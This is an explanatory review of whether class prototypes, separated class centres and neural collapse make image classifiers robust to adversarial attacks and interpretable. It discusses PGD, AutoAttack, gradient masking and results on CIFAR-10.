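# Class Prototypes and Human Concepts in Image Classifiers: Do They Bring Robustness and Interpretability?

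## What a class prototype is, and what robustness and human match mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all modern image classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. This arithmetic uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Neural networks are accurate but have some well-known faults. Someone who knows how can change the label by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. Accuracy also drops on pictures that differ from the training set in some harmless way, such as blur. And it is hard to find out why a network chose a particular label.

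Some researchers try to fix all of these problems at once by giving the classifier a clear typical representation of each class, called a *class prototype*, or by making it arrange images according to concepts that people use. This is appealing because people seem to have a notion of a typical cat, and a few altered pixels don't fool them, so perhaps the two are connected. The answer depends partly on evidence and partly on definitions, because "prototype" and "robust" each have several meanings.

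### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs that researchers often use because experiments on it need little computing power. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck.

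The network works in two stages. The larger part, the *feature extractor*, turns the 3,072 numbers into another list, usually some hundreds long: the image's *features*. If we read those numbers as coordinates, the image becomes a point in *feature space*, where we can measure how far it lies from other images. The last layer then computes a score for each class $k$ by multiplying every feature by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant:

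$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

Here $z$ is the list of features, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and the constant for that class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score as the label. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

There are no prototypes in that description, but they are easy to find. Suppose each class had a centre $c_k$ in feature space, and the rule was to pick the nearest centre. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, expand the squared distance:

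$$-\|z-c_k\|^2 = -\|z\|^2 + 2c_k \cdot z - \|c_k\|^2$$

The term $\|z\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class wins. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is exactly an ordinary last layer with $w_k = 2c_k$ and $b_k = -\|c_k\|^2$. For example, if the cat centre is at (3, 1), the dog centre is at (1, 3) and a new image is at (2.5, 1.5), the squared distances are 0.5 to cat and 4.5 to dog. The linear scores are 8 for cat and 4 for dog, so cat wins by 4 under both calculations.

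The translation also works in the other direction. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020) proved in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* that an ordinary softmax classifier always picks the class whose centre is nearest, provided the number of feature dimensions is at least the number of classes minus one. They add the same vector to every class's weights, which shifts all the scores equally and so changes no decision. A suitable choice of vector gives all the weight vectors the same length, and the class with the highest score is then also the one with the nearest centre.

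Every classifier of this kind has class centres, even if its designers did not intend it. The centres come from the weights of the last layer and need not lie near the average of the class's images. Many networks produce only features that are zero or positive, while a centre may have negative coordinates, so images may never get close to it. The rule also picks the nearest centre, however far away it is. Each class's region is a cone that extends to infinity in feature space, and Hess and colleagues point out that an image far from every centre can still get a label with high confidence.

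A "prototype-based" classifier differs from other classifiers in how its designers control the class centres. They may force each centre to equal the average of its class, fix its position before training, or tie it to a real photograph. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), for example, uses a single vector per class as both the prototype and the last-layer weights, and trains the network so that images of the class gather around it.

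### Typical birds and remembered birds

In psychology, the idea of a prototype rests on the finding that some members of a category are better examples of it than others. Eleanor Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* (1978) summarised a decade of evidence against the older view that a category has a definition, which a thing either meets or fails to meet. People overwhelmingly agree on how good an example of a category something is, even when they disagree about where the category ends. For instance, they rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. These typicality ratings predict behaviour. People are quicker to confirm that typical members belong to the category and name them first when asked for a list, and children learn them earlier. Typical members also share more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with neighbouring categories.

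Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, showed that people need not compare new things with a stored prototype to classify them. In their exemplar theory, people remember individual examples, and the evidence for "bird" is the new thing's summed similarity to all remembered birds, divided by its summed similarity to everything remembered. An average bird is then easy to classify because it resembles many remembered birds, even though no average is stored. In four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, this theory fitted people's answers better than a class of theories that included prototype theories.

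Prototype and exemplar models perform more evenly on photographs. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, collected 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and fitted both kinds of model to them in several feature spaces. The better prototype models, which make one comparison per class, did about as well as exemplar models, which make a thousand. The choice of feature space mattered much more than the choice between the two kinds of model. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* (2023) describes compromise models that keep several prototypes for one category, one per cluster of similar members.

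A class centre in a network's feature space differs from the prototypes Rosch studied. It is an exact list of numbers that anyone with the weights can print out. A prototype in a person's mind may not be an object at all, and Rosch called talk of one a "convenient grammatical fiction" for what experiments measure, which is people's judgements of how typical things are. The typical member of a category also isn't always the average one, which is what a class mean gives. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, remarks that people judge robins to be very typical birds, but robins are hardly average. A network's bird centre could therefore be in the exact middle of its bird photographs and still not match anything a person would call a typical bird. Since nobody can read mental representations directly, researchers can only compare what the network does with what people do.

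### Four ways for a prototype to be good

When a paper attributes a result to "better prototypes", the phrase may refer to any of four properties, and a classifier can have one without the others.

The classes may be **compact**, with images of the same class close together. To measure this, we can divide the average squared distance of images from their class mean by something on the same scale, such as the average squared distance between class means. A ratio of zero means that each class has shrunk to a point. The division is necessary because a network can multiply all its features by ten and divide its last-layer weights by ten without changing any score, so the distance within classes is meaningless on its own. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the untidiness of ordinary training to this freedom to rescale.

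The **centres may be far apart**. Angles measure this better than raw distances, for the same reason. The relevant angle is the one between each pair of class means after subtracting the overall average from every mean. With $K$ classes, the widest angle that can separate all pairs equally has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, which is about 96 degrees for ten classes.

A prototype may be **faithful** to what the classifier computes. Some systems justify a label by highlighting a region of the picture and showing a stored example that it supposedly resembles. Researchers can test this explanation by blurring the highlighted region or covering it with grey, recording how far the class score falls, and repeating the process on other regions of equal size. They need the comparison because grey boxes are unusual in photographs and may change the score wherever they are placed. If altering the highlighted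 region makes no more difference than altering the others, the highlight is not a faithful explanation of the score.

Finally, a prototype may **match human concepts**. Battleday and colleagues had about 50 answers per image, so they could check whether a model's ranking of the ten classes agreed with people's, and how often its second choice matched theirs. The second test is informative because most images have an obvious first answer. Other researchers ask people how similar pairs of pictures are and compare the answers with distances in feature space, as Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues did in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (2017). Researchers usually call this kind of agreement *representational alignment*.

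Compactness and human match can conflict. If a bird class has shrunk to a single point, the robin and the penguin are in the same place, so their distances to the centre no longer reflect which one people find more typical.

### Fooling a classifier on purpose

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The *perturbation budget*, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change allowed. If $x$ is an image that the classifier labels correctly, then an adversarial example is any valid image $x'$ with $\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$ that the classifier mislabels.

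The budget depends on how one measures the size of a change, so a robustness figure can be interpreted only with its measure and budget. *VanillaBench* (2026), which studies how much accuracy classifiers lose when made robust, uses the two standard budgets for CIFAR-10. The first lets each colour value change independently by up to 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255 (the $\ell_\infty$ measure, with $\epsilon = 8/255$). The second limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1 (the $\ell_2$ measure). An attacker who spread the second budget evenly over all 3,072 colour values could change each by a little over 2 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

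*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still labels correctly when an attacker alters the images. Most papers have used an attack called *PGD*, or projected gradient descent. The attacker has a copy of the network and computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the network's error. The attacker then moves each value a small step in the direction that increases the error. If the total change exceeds the budget, the attacker replaces the image with the nearest one allowed. The attacker repeats these steps, perhaps a hundred times.

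If PGD fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or PGD missed one, and the failure alone does not show which. True robust accuracy counts only images with no adversarial example within the budget, while measured accuracy also includes images where the attack missed one. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A better attack can lower the measured figure toward the true value.

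*Certified robustness* is the share of images that are correctly labelled and have a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the label. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the developers reported 96.38% robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on it, which left 95.32%, 94.88%, 96.84% and 93.97% of images correctly labelled. Only 93.96% were correctly labelled under all four. The true value therefore lies between the 93.32% guaranteed by proof and the 93.96% left by the attacks, which is an unusually narrow range.

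Upper bounds can also be far too high. PGD follows a slope, and a defence can flatten that slope without removing the adversarial examples, which is called *gradient masking*. This often happens by accident. When the network's probability for the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the usual training loss is computed as exactly zero, and PGD has no slope to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model where the gradient was zero for almost every colour value. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work again.

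This is a particular concern for prototype methods. If scores are negative squared distances to class centres, an image at its own class centre scores higher for that class than for another by the squared distance between the two centres. Multiplying all distances in feature space by ten makes that gap a hundred times larger. The labels and adversarial examples stay the same, but the gradient that PGD needs may vanish.

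Croce and Hein built *AutoAttack* to catch such failures without any tuning by hand. It combines four attacks:

- A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- The same search with a different loss, which divides one gap between scores by another, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
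- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label instead of the most damaging change within the budget.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. On 49 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it.

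Even so, its designers offered it as a minimum. A fixed set of attacks isn't tailored to a particular defence, as an *adaptive attack* is. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. If it compares images with prototypes, the attacker can replace the usual loss with one that pushes the image's features towards the prototype of a wrong class. Adaptive attacks are hard to standardise because there is no general procedure for designing them, and withstanding a weak one is little evidence that a defence is robust.

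The defence that has held up best is *adversarial training*. At every step of training, PGD or something like it attacks the current images, and the network learns from the attacked versions with their correct labels:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ largest. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$. TRADES, a variant from 2019, trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's output for an attacked image differs from its output for the clean original. The weight on the penalty controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

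Adversarial training improves robustness enough to make the effect of prototypes hard to isolate. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes*, like many other methods, trains on attacked images as well as shaping its class centres. If such a classifier is robust, only the improvement over the same adversarial training without prototypes can be attributed to them.

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the training images and the images a classifier is later used on, such as new backgrounds, fog, or drawings in place of photographs. These changes are often far larger than an adversarial budget allows, but no attacker has chosen them to make this particular network fail. A classifier can therefore handle blur well and still fail against PGD, or the reverse, so testing one kind of robustness is a poor substitute for testing the other.

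### Three claims

**Good prototypes cause adversarial robustness.** *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) makes the claim in a strong form: if designers place the prototypes far apart before training, the classifier becomes about as robust as one with adversarial training, without ever seeing an attacked image. (The same paper grants that compact classes alone leave a model vulnerable.) There is some theory behind the idea. Hess and colleagues proved that a change which moves an image from one class to another must be at least as large as

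$$\frac{\text{distance between the two centres} - \text{distance of the original from its centre} - \text{distance of the altered image from the new centre}}{L}$$

where $L$ is the most by which the feature extractor can magnify a small change to the image. Compact classes and distant centres both make the top of the fraction larger. But a network that doubles the distances by doubling $L$ has gained nothing. The formula also depends on where the altered image ends up, which the attacker decides. An image that lands just across the border, far from both centres, can bring the top of the fraction down to zero, and then the guarantee is empty.

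**Good prototypes help under distribution shift.** Koromilas and colleagues report that their training method, which produces compact and evenly spread classes, lowers the error on ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs corrupted with noise, blur, weather effects and other distortions. The argument is that wide gaps between classes allow a corruption to change an image's features without moving them across a class boundary. This assumes that the change in features is small, which is not guaranteed because feature extractors learn from clean photographs.

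**Good prototypes make decisions understandable.** This claim depends on faithfulness and human match, and little on the geometry of the classes. A person who sees a stored picture of a beak beside the beak in a new photograph will probably feel that the label makes sense. That feeling is evidence about the classifier only if the beak affected the score and what the network treats as similar also looks similar to the person.

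## Classifiers trained to place class centres far apart

The most direct way to test whether good prototypes cause adversarial robustness is to build a classifier with compact, widely separated classes and then attack it. Two groups did this in 2019 and reported that accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to between a quarter and a third, with hardly any loss of clean accuracy. In 2020, other researchers attacked the same classifiers with better methods and reduced their accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

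### Fixed centres and learned centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, chose the class centres before training and never moved them. All centres lie at the same distance from the origin, at the widest angles that can separate every pair equally. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. Training then minimises the *Max-Mahalanobis centre loss*, named after this arrangement:

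$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_y\|^2$$

Here $z$ is the image's list of features and $\mu_y$ is the centre of its correct class. The loss is zero only when $z$ equals $\mu_y$. A new image gets the label of the nearest centre.

Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the gaps between class scores. A network can keep lowering this loss by pushing an image's features further out, so the images of a class spread over a large region. An earlier method added a loss term that pulls features towards a class centre, which moves during training. A network can minimise this term by shrinking all features and centres to zero, so the term works only alongside cross-entropy, and the two conflict. Pang and colleagues used fixed centres, which cannot shrink, so they could drop the cross-entropy loss.

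Their argument for tight clusters starts from a theoretical result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018): learning to classify robustly can take far more training images than learning to classify accurately. Pang and colleagues proposed to get more out of the existing images by crowding them together in feature space, so that each has many neighbours of its own class. They showed that the density of class $k$ around a point with loss $C$ is proportional to

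$$\frac{N_k\,p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images in the class, $p_k(C)$ describes how many of them have a loss near $C$, and $d$ is the number of features. With 64 features, moving the same images to half the loss makes them about three billion times as dense. But these are all unaltered training images. Packing them together puts no constraint on where the network sends an altered one, which is the only thing that matters to an attacker.

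Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, let the network learn its centres during training. They kept the ordinary loss and added a *Prototype Conformity Loss*, which for each image is

$$\|z-c_y\| - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\|z-c_j\| + \|c_y-c_j\|\Big)$$

The first term pulls the image towards its own centre $c_y$. The sum pushes the image away from the other $K-1$ centres and pushes the centres away from each other. The loss was applied at three depths of a 110-layer network so that the classes would start to separate before the last layer.

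The argument for placing class centres far apart is based on margins. An attacker with a given budget can move an image's features only within some region. If every such region has a radius of at most $\lambda$, and the features of images from different classes always lie more than $2\lambda$ apart, the regions cannot overlap and the attack fails. The argument is correct, but nothing in the loss keeps $\lambda$ small, and a network that stretches feature space stretches the regions too.

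Both papers reported higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than ordinary training gave. Pang and colleagues attacked a 32-layer network with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 24.8% with their loss and 3.6% with the ordinary loss, while clean accuracy was 92.7% and 92.9% respectively. Robust accuracy was 18.4% when the centres were random instead of evenly spread, and they took this as evidence that dense clusters and wide angles both help. Mustafa and colleagues reported 27.2% under 10 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, against 0.01% with ordinary training. They applied their loss at three depths in the network to get this result, and got 13.6% when they applied it only near the output.

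### Aiming at the wrong centre

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, one of which was the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. They noted that the reasoning behind this defence is complicated but that the finished classifier does something very simple: it picks the nearest centre. So they moved the image's features straight towards a wrong centre, by minimising

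$$\|z(x')-\mu_i\|^2$$

over the allowed images $x'$. They repeated this for each wrong class $i$. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell to under 0.5%.

The standard version of PGD had missed these adversarial examples because of gradient masking. Pang and colleagues placed the centres at distance 10 from the origin, so the squared distance between any two of the ten is about 222. Tramèr and colleagues found score gaps of about that size in the real classifier, with the highest score near 0 and the rest near −200. A gap of 200 gives a wrong class a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which the computer rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18% this time, so the attack needed a different loss.

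Croce and Hein tested how the choice of loss affects attacks on a 110-layer version of the same defence, which classified 93.52% of clean images correctly. Accuracy was 89.48% under AutoAttack's version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It fell to 0.00% when the attack used the loss that ignores the scale of the scores and targeted each wrong class.

Pang and colleagues tested their defence with an adaptive attack, replacing the cross-entropy loss in PGD with their own centre loss, and their published figures come from that attack. Tramèr and colleagues are therefore not quite right to write that the defence had never faced one. The attack had two modes, each with a weakness.

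In the first mode, the attack pushed the features away from the correct centre in any direction, which need not change the label. If features move outwards from the origin, past their own centre, they get further from it, but it always remains the nearest one. In the appendix, Pang and colleagues recommend a different loss for changing the label, one that compares the distances to two centres. But they used it only in an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, not in PGD.

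In the second mode, the attack moved the features towards a chosen wrong centre, using the same loss as Tramèr and colleagues. It left 26.6% of images correctly classified after 50 steps. The main difference seems to be that Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class, and an attack that fails to get an image classified as a truck may still get it classified as a cat.

Pang and colleagues also tried to rule out gradient masking with an attack that estimates the gradient from random samples. It left 57% of images correctly classified with 128 samples per estimate and 37% with 8,192. They took this fall towards the PGD figure as a sign that the robustness was real, but this attack and PGD both missed most of the adversarial examples, so their agreement is poor evidence of robustness. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, also left 35.82% of images correctly classified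 on the 110-layer network.

The Prototype Conformity Loss was first tested against a weaker attack. Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so the steps only just added up to the budget and left the attack little room to correct a bad start. Tramèr and colleagues criticise the same setting in the evaluation of another defence. When Croce and Hein ran 100 steps with an adaptive step size, the attack reduced accuracy to 8.16% with just the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the full set of attacks in AutoAttack reduced it to 0.28%.

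Mustafa and colleagues had made the usual checks for gradient masking. Many-step attacks did more damage than one-step attacks, attackers with access to the network did better than those without, and larger budgets lowered accuracy. They had also attacked the combined training loss, which changed the result by about a tenth of a point. The classifier passed all these checks but still had almost no robustness.

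The table gives Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with the plain adversarial training of Madry and colleagues (2018) for comparison. All accuracies are percentages.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype Conformity Loss | ResNet-110 | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | ResNet-110 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 |
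| Centre loss with adversarial training | ResNet-32 | 80.89 | 55.0 | 43.48 |
| Plain adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |

These results are conclusive for the first two rows, because each adversarial example proves that the model can be fooled, whereas a failed attack would not prove that it is robust. Eight of the 49 models in the study lost more than 30 points, including the models trained with these two prototype losses.

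A network can have very distant class centres and no robustness if it magnifies small changes to an image. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, can move a CIFAR-10 image a straight-line distance of at most 1.74. The Max-Mahalanobis centres are about 14.9 apart, so an image whose features lie exactly on its class centre must move at least about 7.5 in feature space before its label changes. The attack can succeed on such an image only if the network magnifies the change at least fourfold.

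The failure also undermines the smaller experiments in both papers. Evenly spread centres did better than random ones, and three depths did better than one, when tested with attacks that missed nearly all the adversarial examples of the finished defence. Those differences may only show which version's adversarial examples were harder for a weak attack to find.

### What the centre loss adds to adversarial training

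The last two rows of the table are not a fair test of the centre loss, because the classifier trained with plain adversarial training is a much larger network. It is slightly more robust than the classifier that combines adversarial training with the centre loss, and about six points more accurate on clean images. A closer match in the same study is a ResNet-18 that Wong, Rice and Kolter trained with a one-step form of adversarial training, which takes less compute. Its accuracy was 43.21% under AutoAttack and 83.34% on clean images, so the centre loss still shows no clear advantage.

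Pang and colleagues made the fairer comparison by training the same 32-layer network with each loss, using the same kind of adversarial training. Under 50 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 53.9% with the ordinary loss and 55.0% with the centre loss. Clean accuracy was 80.9% and 81.8%, respectively.

A real gain of about one point would be modest but useful. However, AutoAttack lowered the 55.0% figure by 11.5 points, compared with only 3 points for the plain classifier of Madry and colleagues. Croce and Hein did not test the 32-layer network with the ordinary loss, so these figures don't show whether any of the gain remains under AutoAttack.

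There is good reason to doubt that the centre-loss network's one-point lead under PGD reflects greater robustness. The network classified 57.07% of images correctly under AutoAttack's cross-entropy search, but only 43.50% under the search with the scale-free loss. The plain classifier's figures were 44.75% and 44.28%. The centre loss was therefore still interfering with the cross-entropy attack after adversarial training, and that interference could easily produce a one-point lead under PGD.

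Tramèr and colleagues describe another danger of combining a new loss with adversarial training. Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training finds real adversarial examples. If the new loss makes that attack worse at finding them, the network trains on easy cases and can end up less robust than with adversarial training alone.

### Repulsive prototypes without attacked images

*Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* cites these results from Tramèr and colleagues, notes that the Max-Mahalanobis centres had not proved effective, and proposes placing the centres further apart. Before training, an optimisation procedure pushes the centres apart, using a space of 100 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The network then learns from clean images alone to place each image near the centre of its class.

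This seems unlikely to fix the problem. Ten centres need only nine dimensions to reach the widest possible equal angles, and the Max-Mahalanobis centres had already reached them, so adding dimensions cannot widen the angles further. The procedure can still increase the raw distances between centres, but a network can match any increase by scaling up its features.

The reported figures are nevertheless much higher than those of 2019. A ResNet-18 classified 92.0% of clean images correctly. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 51.3% with 20 steps and 48.4% with 100. The same network with ordinary training had 93.7% clean accuracy and no robustness. For comparison, the paper quotes 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES on a much larger network. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the repulsive prototypes gave 71.7% clean accuracy and 20.0% under 100 steps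 of PGD.

The paper tests the classifier with PGD and a transfer attack, which creates adversarial examples on a different network and tries them on this one. Under the transfer attack, the classifier still labels 72.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. PGD does more damage, so the paper concludes that the classifier does not mask gradients, but the Prototype Conformity Loss had passed the same check. The paper doesn't report results for AutoAttack or for an attack that targets the centres of wrong classes, although the latter had broken the closest earlier method.

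The classifier kept more than 60% of its robust accuracy when the attack budget doubled. This is a warning sign, although the paper presents it as a strength, because a slow decline can mean that the attack is failing for reasons unrelated to the budget. Pang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, where doubling the budget lowered accuracy only from 24.8% to 17.5%. In their experiments with adversarial training and the ordinary loss, the same doubling cut accuracy from 47.8% to 16.0%.

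This suspicion is unproven, and no one appears to have tested the method independently. But 48.4% is only an upper bound, and judging by the history of similar defences, the true figure is probably far lower.

### Prototypes on top of adversarial training

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, make a more modest claim and test it better. Their method, Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes or Adv-DPNP, combines adversarial training with prototypes that double as last-layer weights and all have the same length. The training loss has three parts:

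- The ordinary loss plus a pull towards the correct prototype, for clean and attacked images alike.
- A push between each prototype and its nearest rival.
- A consistency penalty much like the one in TRADES.

Training uses attacked images to update the feature extractor but not the prototypes. The aim is for each prototype to represent the clean images of its class, and for the network to learn to map attacked images back to it.

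Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues compared this with four other forms of adversarial training, all on a ResNet-18. The four were plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART (which treats misclassified images differently), and AT-HE (which fixes the lengths of features and weights). The AutoAttack percentages are for a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
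|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.78 | 48.20 | 57.91 | 24.98 |
| TRADES | 81.38 | 49.00 | 57.99 | 25.06 |
| MART | 79.60 | 48.18 | 53.64 | 25.61 |
| AT-HE | 80.28 | 47.29 | 57.11 | 25.73 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 49.18 | 59.77 | 25.39 |

Adv-DPNP's robustness looks genuine. Running PGD for 500 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy by less than a point, and attacking the full training loss instead of cross-entropy lowered it by 0.3 points. However, the gain in robustness is small. On CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP beats plain adversarial training by about one point and TRADES by 0.18 points, or 18 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, two other methods are more robust. Clean accuracy improves more clearly, by 0.85 points over the best alternative on CIFAR-10 and 1.78 on CIFAR-100.

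Even these gains may not come from the prototypes. Plain adversarial training learns only from attacked images, while Adv-DPNP also learns from clean ones and adds the consistency penalty. Both changes can affect the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues do not report a version that keeps these two changes and leaves out the pull and push on the prototypes, so the prototypes' contribution is unknown. If they do help, a reasonable guess is that they add one point of robust accuracy.

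Their measurements of feature space are more informative about the general claim. The closest pair of class centres was 94.5 degrees apart in Adv-DPNP, near the maximum of about 96, and 64.9 degrees apart after plain adversarial training. Thirty extra degrees went with one extra point of robust accuracy. The network with no defence at all had its closest centres 75.5 degrees apart, wider than in any of the four comparison methods. It also had the most compact classes on clean images, relative to the distances between them. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. (Ordinary training often produces tight, evenly spaced clusters without any special loss.)

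When images were attacked, the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them rose from 0.029 to 0.597 in the undefended network, but only from 0.059 to 0.084 in Adv-DPNP. Compactness under attack therefore goes with robustness, but it is close to a restatement of robustness, because an attack has failed if the attacked images stay near the correct class centre.

### Newer attempts

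Researchers are still combining class separation with adversarial training. For each attacked image, *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) finds the nearest features from another class and removes the part of the image's features that points in their direction.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that the distance rule itself makes networks more robust. In one experiment, an ordinarily trained network with a distance-based last layer kept high accuracy under a small attack that made accuracy collapse with the usual last layer. This happens because a given change in the features usually alters a distance by a smaller percentage than it alters a weighted sum.

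But the label depends only on the gaps between scores, not on the percentage by which each score changes. All the squared distances share the term $\|z\|^2$, which makes each score larger and each percentage change smaller without affecting any decision. The experiment is also weaker than it looks, because it relied on AutoAttack's version of PGD, and one form of that attack had left the Max-Mahalanobis classifier at 89% accuracy when the true figure was zero.

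Wang's main proposal adds prototypes to networks that are already adversarially trained. It mixes long-running class centres with temporary ones computed from the current batch of images, using labels from the original last layer. A tiny change to an image can switch one of those labels and change the temporary centres abruptly, which makes gradients unreliable. Wang says a standard test would therefore give "a false sense of security", and instead runs AutoAttack on several substitute models, including the original classifier, then tests the resulting images on the full system.

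Wang reports that the added prototypes make existing robust models more robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The comparison may favour the prototypes, because AutoAttack can follow the original network's gradients directly but reaches the new system only through substitutes, which are more likely to miss adversarial examples. An attack designed for the mixed prototypes would test the gain better.

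None of these methods limits how much the network can amplify a small change in the input, which was the weakness in 2019. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) belongs to a separate line of work that sets such a limit, so the distance between prototypes can support a robustness guarantee.

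## Neural collapse: tight class clusters and what attacks do to them

If ordinary training goes on for long enough, a network's classes often become compact and widely separated, in the same arrangement that Pang and colleagues imposed with their fixed centres. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) documented this in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and named it *neural collapse*. It gives researchers a cleaner test of whether good class geometry causes robustness, because there is no special loss that might interfere with an attack.

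### The four conditions

During training, a network usually learns to label every training image correctly. The loss is still above zero at that point because the probabilities of the correct labels are below 1, and many researchers keep training to lower it. Papyan and colleagues studied this late phase in three kinds of network on seven image collections, training each network for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training images).

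Let $z$ be the features of a training image, $\mu_k$ the mean of the features in class $k$, and $\mu_G$ the average of all the class means. The direction from the overall average to a class mean is

$$u_k = \frac{\mu_k-\mu_G}{\|\mu_k-\mu_G\|}$$

Neural collapse consists of four trends, where the arrow means "approaches as training continues":

1. Each class shrinks to its mean: $z \to \mu_k$ for every training image of class $k$.
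2. The class means become equally distant from the overall average, and the angles between them become equal and as wide as possible: $\|\mu_k-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_j-\mu_G\| \to 0$ and $u_k \cdot u_j \to -1/(K-1)$ for every two different classes $k$ and $j$.
3. The last-layer weights line up with the class means: $w_k/\|w_k\| - u_k \to 0$.
4. The classifier picks the class with the nearest mean: $\arg\max_k\,(w_k \cdot z + b_k) \to \arg\min_k \|z-\mu_k\|$.

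The angle follows from the differences $\mu_k-\mu_G$ adding up to zero. If they all have the same length, the $K$ directions $u_k$ add up to zero too. If every pair of directions has the same cosine $q$, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)q$, and setting this to zero gives $q = -1/(K-1)$. No wider common angle is possible, because a squared length cannot be negative. For ten classes the cosine is $-1/9$ and the angle is 96.4 degrees. For a hundred classes the angle is 90.6 degrees.

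Hess and colleagues showed that every softmax classifier picks the class with the nearest centre, but these centres need not lie near the class averages. After collapse, the class averages are the centres. A fully collapsed network is therefore a prototype classifier, even if it wasn't designed as one.

### Why collapse might help

Papyan and colleagues wrote that this geometry brings "better robustness", and they supported the claim with theory and a measurement.

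In the theory, a designer places the class means anywhere within a fixed distance of the origin. Random noise then shifts each image's features, and a linear classifier guesses the class. Papyan and colleagues proved that the equal-angle arrangement is best when the noise is very small. An attacker, however, chooses the change and makes it in the pixels rather than directly in the features.

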